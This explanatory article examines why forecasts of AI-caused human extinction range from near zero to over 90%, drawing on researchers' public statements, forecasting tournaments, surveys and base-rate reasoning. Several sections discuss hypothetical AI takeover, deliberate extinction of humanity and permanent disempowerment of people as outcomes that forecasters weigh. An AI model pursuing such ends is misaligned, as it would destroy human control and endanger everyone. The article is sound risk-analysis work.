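# Why estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differ so widely

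## What forecasters say and how an estimate is made

Researchers, forecasters and philosophers disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction. Most of the worry is that developers will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Some forecasters also count misuse, such as terrorists designing a pandemic with an AI system's help. People who follow the question often sum up their view as a single probability that AI causes a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). They often don't say which catastrophe they mean or by what date.

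Published estimates range from about zero to more than 90%. There are no past cases to count, so forecasters have to rely on a series of judgments, such as which earlier events are similar and how far to trust an untested argument. Two careful people can differ modestly on several of these judgments and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Public estimates in late 2026

The most widely seen estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed in a post that Axios reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic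 did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team lead at the company, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability.

Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, so the actual estimate could be 12% or 40%. It also concerns future systems. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quoted Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low and that the danger lies in AI that builds smarter versions of itself. The Next Web pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the figure is Hubinger's personal belief, not a company forecast or a measurement.

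Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the next day. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in each of the second and third years. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" if this happened, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented Christiano as backing Hubinger. That fits the tone of Christiano's statement, but Christiano's figures don't closely support Hubinger's number.

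Similar figures had circulated for years. Axios collected several in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Some critics took Hubinger's post for marketing by a company weeks away from a stock listing, but that does not explain Hinton's estimate or the numbers people in the field gave long before there was a listing to promote.

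The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives an estimate at the high end. In *The Problem*, its research leadership put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. A reader who expects such a response could accept MIRI's whole analysis and still give a much lower estimate.

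People at the low end seldom give a percentage. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to the September posts in *One resignation turned the embers*, calling complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing but treating AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks as real subjects for debate. Lambert expects slower progress than recursive self-improvement implies, which is the idea that AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI until progress escapes human control. Lambert argues that current systems are superb at mathematics and software but weak in intuition and creativity, and that people remain a bottleneck in building models and deciding where the computing power goes. This is a serious argument about the next several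 years, but it does less to lower a forecast that runs to 2100, since a slow process has time to finish by then.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a related argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He described today's AI agents as ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. He doubted that such agents "on their own" could become superintelligent or an existential risk, though he expected them to do a lot of harm. His argument doesn't cover other AI designs, so it's hard to translate into a probability of extinction this century.

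Insiders and outsiders each have an explanation for why the other side is wrong, and the two explanations could both be true. Lambert thinks a religious energy inside the leading labs distorts people's forecasts, while Axios considers it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

### A tournament and a follow-up

Public statements are a poor sample because they come from people who chose to speak and who answered slightly different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has twice asked people on both sides the same questions.

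The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The 169 participants, split almost evenly between the two groups, forecast dozens of questions, wrote out their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds.

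Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute rewarded participants for written arguments that others found persuasive and for accurately guessing what other participants would forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review *The Extinction Tournament*, mentions that participants were also rewarded for correctly forecasting milestones on the way to disaster, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

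In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall to under 5,000 people as extinction. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among experts on all the risks combined and 1% among superforecasters. Experts gave higher figures across the board, but of the individual risks, AI had the largest gap in percentage points. Few participants changed their minds, even though the tournament offered money for persuading others.

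The expertise behind the 3% is disputed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most of the others, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, but could see only a small fraction of the participants. The institute described its experts as including well-published AI researchers from top industrial and academic labs. Readers of the tournament paper noted under the institute's announcement that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were the ones most interested in existential risk, their median was probably higher than the estimate AI experts in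 general would have given in 2022. These figures make the 3% a weak guide to expert opinion, though they don't show that it is wrong as a forecast.

The gap may also have existed because the two groups hadn't talked enough, or because superforecasters hadn't properly absorbed the case for concern. The institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together after agreeing on what evidence would change each side's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it worked.

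The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. The researchers wanted concerned participants who were likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records, so forecasting skill did not cleanly separate the two groups.

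The work took eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read essays arguing for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarize the opposing view before looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

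The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe can be either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so these figures cover a broader set of outcomes than the XPT's extinction medians.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
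| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Much of the small movement in the medians was due to the news. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had come out just before the study began, and governments were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the policy response, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who was correcting a typing error.

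The gap between 0.12% and 20% shows how far apart thoughtful people can remain after weeks of structured argument. It doesn't measure how common either view is, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked people for their disagreement. Many of the skeptics described even their own forecasts as worryingly high, and one wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

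All of these figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 to 100%. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance considers it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, is based on a count of flights. This difference is part of why the September posts sounded so strange outside the field. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

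Subjective probabilities can also depend heavily on the format in which people give them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in X") than when they answered in percentages. One likely reason is that percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 99, while odds bring to mind lotteries. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it was weaker among the tournament's participants, since the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but very small probabilities, like those the skeptics give, are the least studied part of forecasting.

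A standard way to estimate a probability is to start with an initial belief and revise it in light of the evidence. Suppose a schoolteacher has a sore throat and wants to know whether it is strep, a bacterial infection, and that 1 in 10 adults with a sore throat have strep. Adults with sore throats are the reference class, the set of past cases that the teacher treats as similar to this one. The base rate, how often the outcome occurred within that class, is 10%. The teacher can use the base rate as a prior, the probability someone starts from before weighing the evidence specific to the case.

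Now the teacher takes a test. Suppose it comes back positive for 90% of people who have strep and for 10% of people who don't. A positive result is therefore nine times as probable if the teacher has strep as if not, and that nine is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9:

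new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1 to 9 by nine gives 9 to 9, which is even odds, or 50%.

But this teacher spends all day with six-year-olds. Suppose 1 in 3 children with sore throats have strep, and the teacher uses that rate as the starting point. The prior odds are now 1 to 2, the same test raises them to 9 to 2, and the probability is 82%. The whole difference comes from the choice of reference class, since the test and the arithmetic are both sound, and Bayes' rule can't determine which class is right. Doctors could settle the question by collecting data on schoolteachers, but no such data can be collected for AI and extinction, so people can go on disagreeing about the class indefinitely.

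The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much weight someone gave a piece of evidence. Before the XPT results came out, Alexander put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. After seeing the tournament's much lower medians, Alexander lowered the estimate to between 20% and 25%, or odds of between 1 to 4 and 1 to 3. Alexander did no calculation and described this as the largest reduction that seemed intuitively right. It was a mild update, equivalent to a likelihood ratio between one half and two thirds.

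Odds measure the disagreement better than percentage points do. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave odds of about 1 to 830 and the median concerned participant 1 to 4. To move from the lower figure to the higher, a skeptic would need evidence roughly 200 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Between two and three independent positive strep tests would supply evidence that strong. The AI debate lacks evidence of that quality, with error rates that both sides accept in advance. In the XPT, which asked about extinction alone, the same calculation gives a gap of only about eight times between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

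Forecasts varied far more within the skeptic group than between the two groups. The skeptics' final forecasts ran from one in a million to one in fifty, a factor of about 20,000 in odds, while the concerned participants' forecasts spanned a factor of about 50. The most worried skeptic, at 2%, nearly agreed with the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%. To forecast one in a million, a skeptic must be nearly certain that several separate worries are all mistaken, whereas thinking each of them fairly unlikely is enough for a forecast of 2%.

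Waiting will do little to settle who was right. The median AI expert put humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 at 97%, and the median superforecaster put it at 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio in favor of the superforecasters would be only 1.03, which is very weak evidence. Any progress has to come from examining how people reach their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found that forecasts for the years to 2030 explained little of the difference between their groups. Assumptions about how the world usually works and which kinds of argument deserve trust seemed to explain more.

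Anyone making an estimate, or judging someone else's, has to answer roughly the following questions. Few people take them strictly in order, and many answer some of them without noticing.

1. Which outcome is the number about, and by what date? Hubinger's decade and the XPT's 2100 are different questions even where the outcome is the same.
2. Which past cases does this one resemble, and what starting probability do they suggest?
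3. Do smarter agents generally overpower less smart ones? People who assume so start from a high number and look for reasons to lower it.
4. If that pattern holds among species and human societies, does it carry over to machines that people design and train?
5. Does the burden of proof fall on those who predict catastrophe or on those who doubt it? The answer decides what happens to the estimate when the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.
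6. Should the claim stay whole, or should the estimator break it into steps and multiply their probabilities? If so, into which steps?
7. How far should new evidence, such as an AI system's misconduct in a test, move the number?
8. How much should other people's estimates count, whose should count most, and how does one combine them?

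## Fixing what counts as catastrophe, and by when

Much of the spread in published estimates comes from people answering different questions, and an estimate's meaning can change as others repeat it. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" when asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed him at 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Two days after that, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. His quoted words mention neither extinction nor a date, although Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Since forecasting specialists made this slip, similar ones are likely in any list of famous people's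 estimates.

### What the main studies count

People use "doom" for at least four outcomes: mass death, a collapse without recovery, extinction and a permanent loss of human control.

The usual threshold for a catastrophe measured in deaths is more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, which today means over 800 million people. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call risks of about this size catastrophic and reserve "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its potential. The 1918 flu, one of their historical examples of a catastrophe, would fall well short of the 10% threshold, even though it killed 50 to 100 million people.

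Other researchers count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026), announcing the results, defined such outcomes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to meet the financial threshold. The top level of MIT FutureTech's severity scale runs from a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% comes from the worst cases.

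In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues counted either extinction or a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe. They defined the collapse, which would leave survivors, as a world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. One skeptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because the skeptic noticed that a collapse before 2100 counts even if the last people die much later. The skeptic then lowered it to 0.2%, partly because the world economy in 2022 was about a hundred times the $1 trillion limit, and the skeptic worked out that falling below it would probably require the death of at least 85% of people.

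People could also lose control of the future without dying. Grey and Segerie treat permanent disempowerment as existential, along with a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Neither is enough under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, so someone who expects AI systems to take over, run a booming economy and keep a few million people alive would have to forecast "no existential catastrophe". Christiano's 15% over three years is for an irreversible loss of control, so it would include that outcome. The most worried participant in the adversarial collaboration lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave people alive.

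The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, gives an idea of how much severity alone can change an estimate, because the same people forecast two outcomes by 2100. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate is between five and eight times the superforecasters' on each question, but comparing the experts' 12% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would wrongly suggest a gap of more than thirty times.

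### The same two groups over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a survey that asked about more outcomes than existential catastrophe, as a participant in the adversarial collaboration had suggested. In the survey, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Well-being is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The table gives most of the results.

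| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2100** | | |
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
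| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, and well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists, but people don't widely deploy it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| **Any of the first six outcomes** | | |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

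The groups disagreed most about the chance that AI kills everyone on purpose. Their median estimates differed by a factor of at least 600, compared with about 18 for extinction through human misuse of AI. For outcomes short of extinction, their estimates differed by a factor of about five at most, and the skeptics thought it more likely that people would end up alive but miserable. The concerned participants gave a very good outcome nearly three times the probability that the skeptics did. They expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. The skeptics gave more weight to outcomes in between, including a one-in-five chance that people build powerful AI and then hold it back.

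Timing explains much of the disagreement. The concerned group put almost all of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics put most of it later, so their totals over a thousand years are closer, at 40% and 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as substantial agreement, but it is weaker than that because the skeptics' 30% could be mostly very low well-being rather than extinction. The skeptics' medians for the period before 2100 add up to 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction and 6.5% for the two kinds of very low well-being, and the researchers didn't ask about extinction alone after 2100. The totals are also rough, since the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%. This can happen because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

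Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". Yet both groups thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the skeptics). The four-century gap therefore comes mostly from disagreement about how long people will stay in charge once AI can outperform them at most mental work. Someone who expects people to stay in charge until 2450, because the world usually changes slowly, can assign only a low probability to an AI deliberately killing everyone before 2100.

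The severity of the outcome also accounts for some of the gap. The skeptics' median forecast for an AI-caused disaster that kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100, was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. The skeptics considered such a disaster roughly ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe. The researchers suggest that possible reasons include the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that society would respond well to an extreme disaster.

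But a 32-fold gap is still large, and the final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100, 20% and 0.12%, are more than 160 times apart even though both groups used the same definition and deadline. Part of that gap comes from different expectations about when AI will gain power, which are disagreements about the world that clearer definitions won't resolve.

### How the speed of AI progress changes the forecast

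The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. It also asked for that chance under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The expert medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and, for the middle row, from its later post on automated forecasts.

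| Assumed progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress by 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, since smaller ones would prompt protective rules first. A headline that "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be accurate only if it included the scenario. When no scenario is specified, the expert figure is 5%, and it refers to mass death, which most of humanity could survive.

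These figures are lower than the XPT's. On nearly the same question in 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 12% by 2100 and its superforecasters gave 2.13%, so LEAP's experts fall between the two. LEAP and the XPT surveyed different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts became less worried over four years of major advances in AI.

The LEAP participants also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%, while the public's figure was 35%. The expert median falls to 2% if the threshold is raised to the death of 10% of humanity and the deadline stays at 2050.

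Two forecasters could expect the same disasters and still report different risks from AI, because "caused by AI" is also ambiguous. If terrorists release a virus that they designed with an AI system's help, a forecaster could count the deaths under AI or under biological weapons. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% assuming slow progress. Forecasters who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it's hard to picture one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and substantial.

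### Wording and answer format

A small change in wording can shift the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in late 2023. It included three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each researcher who got the question saw only one version.

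One group of survey respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A second group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. The difference is unlikely to be a fluke, since the medians were also 5% and 10% when Grace and colleagues asked the same two questions in 2022. Naming a specific mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

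The third version repeated the first but added a deadline of 100 years. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell to 14.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. These researchers may think that if AI is going to destroy or disempower humanity, it will do so within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

Every version combined extinction with disempowerment, so none of these numbers is an estimate of extinction alone. A writer can also choose between the median and the mean. For the first version, the mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

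Grace and colleagues found larger wording effects on questions about timing. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify, although Grace and colleagues note that the questions around the two items also differed. The answer format also mattered. On the task question, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached it after 17. If someone's forecast for 2100 depends on when such AI arrives, the way they frame the timing question could shift their estimated arrival date by decades.

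All of these effects are far smaller than the million-fold gap in the XPT's public sample, where the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in tens of millions when they answered in odds. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may explain much of the gap. Grace and colleagues think the effect might be weaker among their own respondents, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

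Other people's estimates can also influence forecasters. The XPT's background material on AI risk included seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. Some readers of the results suspected that the experts' median of 3% partly reflected those forecasts. If so, the effect on superforecasters was weak, since they had the same material and gave a far lower median.

### Making two published numbers comparable

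Matching the questions more closely can widen the gap between two estimates. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone, or nearly everyone, at more than 10% within a decade, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38% by 2100. These estimates are at least 26 times apart, but Hubinger's deadline is around 2036. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.03% for extinction by 2050, so with more closely matched dates the gap grows to more than 300 times.

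Extending Hubinger's number to 2100 is harder because we don't know how he expects the risk to change over time. If the risk stayed the same every year, 10% per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100. If nearly all of the risk comes during the transition to superintelligence, and that transition happens within the decade, the figure for 2100 would be barely above 10%.

Before comparing two published numbers, a reader can check the following:

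1. **The outcome.** Is it extinction, collapse, a stated number of deaths or loss of control? An estimate for a broad outcome sets a maximum for any narrower outcome it includes. If it mixes extinction with disempowerment, nobody can separate them afterward without asking the forecaster.
2. **The deadline.** A forecast for 2100 can't be lower than the same person's forecast for 2036. To convert one into the other, the reader needs to know when the forecaster expects the danger to be greatest.
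3. **The cause.** Does deliberate misuse by people count, or only AI acting against its developers' wishes? How directly must AI be involved?
4. **The assumptions.** Some numbers hold only if progress is rapid, or if governments fail to act, as with MIRI's "upward of 90%".
5. **The summary.** A median and a mean from the same survey can differ by a factor of three, and a lower bound such as ">10%" is neither.
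6. **The question as people saw it.** The exact wording, the choice between percentages and odds, and any examples or earlier forecasts shown alongside can all matter, especially for very small probabilities.
7. **The date of the forecast and the people who made it.** A change between two surveys may only reflect a change in who answered.

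## Choosing a starting probability from past cases

A forecaster who has settled on an outcome and a deadline still needs a starting probability, or prior. The usual advice is to use a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Philip Tetlock suggesting that people forecast better when they start from a base rate and then adjust for the details of the case.

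People disagree about which past cases are similar to AI. Humanity's survival so far suggests a starting probability far below 1%, while the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived suggests tens of percent.

### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) explains that it arises when people can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. The logician John Venn gave an early example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two base rates support opposite decisions about moving there. He could look for records of English people with tuberculosis, but there may be few, and each further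 detail about him shrinks the class until he is its only member.

Hájek argues that every account of probability that gives useful guidance has a version of this problem, including accounts that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape it by calling their p(doom) subjective. Many philosophers had thought the problem arose only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The man's chance of benefiting is 10% given that he is English and 90% given that he has tuberculosis. Both figures are correct, but he still has to decide which one to act on.

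The problem is more manageable for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer that can compare its forecasts for a million drivers with their actual claims. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can then keep the problem small, although they can't solve it for a single case.

Forecasters use base rates even for events that look unique. When Greece seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote Tetlock's suggestions to compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

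Freitas-Groff tried the same approach on AI, collecting dozens of base rates to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The table shows four of the classes, with the weighted average for each calculated in two ways.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
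| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

The highest estimates largely determine an arithmetic mean, while very low estimates sharply reduce a geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's overall average was 3.8% by the arithmetic method and 0.03% by the geometric one, so the choice of average alone changed the prior by a factor of more than 100. Different combinations of classes and weights gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and set the weights partly by intuition. Most forecasters also rely partly on intuition to choose between classes, usually without writing the weights down.

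### Humanity's survival so far

The longest record is humanity's own survival, which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed a constant yearly risk, μ, which makes the chance of surviving for *t* years e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year, it would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000, about a one in a million chance. The risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

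A 1 in 87,000 yearly risk of human extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural threats combined adds up to about 0.085% over the 74 years to 2100. Even the XPT superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38%, is more than four times as high.

An obvious objection is that only survivors can look back. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* quotes a strong version of it, which is that if intelligent life takes billions of years to appear, any intelligent observers will find that their planet has gone that long without being sterilized, however often disasters sterilize planets like it.

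Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. If the risk had been very high, the few populations that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, so their histories would be short. A long history is therefore still evidence of low risk. In the simplest model, where a single chance event makes a population able to study its past, correcting for the distortion less than doubles the ceiling on the risk, however unlikely that event is.

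The objection holds only if science needed a long and nearly fixed time to develop, making an early start practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bound on natural risks looks solid, and evidence from other species also supports it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are consistent with the bound.

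This ceiling on yearly extinction risk is much less useful for AI because it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious ceiling.

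Advanced AI might similarly remove some of the conditions that kept people safe. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration listed several things that have never existed, including supply chains that could run without people and technology so networked that one strong hacker could seize all of it. The record of human survival therefore covers only a world without them.

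Some of the reasons humanity has survived would still apply. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves, and outpace people's ability to learn and respond. This makes accidental extinction unlikely from almost any cause. It is less reassuring if an AI system is deliberately hunting for survivors, because the system, unlike an asteroid, could adjust its plans.

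Disasters short of extinction have been far more common. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% per year. If the threshold is 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2% per year, which compounds to about a 14% chance of at least one such event by 2100. A forecaster could start from that figure, but would then have to estimate how often such a disaster would cause human extinction, which the historical record doesn't show.

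### Failed alarms and slow adoption

Many skeptics start from past cases involving technology instead. In the adversarial collaboration, one skeptic complained that the concerned group was "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" from theories unlikely to match reality, and added "See: Y2K". Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong, so the skeptic treated it as a warning that clever people can talk themselves into expecting disasters.

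Y2K is an awkward example because companies and governments spent years repairing their software beforehand. The quiet New Year may show that the alarm was false or that people acted on it in time. Other alarms proved correct, such as two chemists' 1974 warning that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. A fair set of past cases has to include every serious alarm about technology, since a set of only failed alarms has a success rate of zero by definition.

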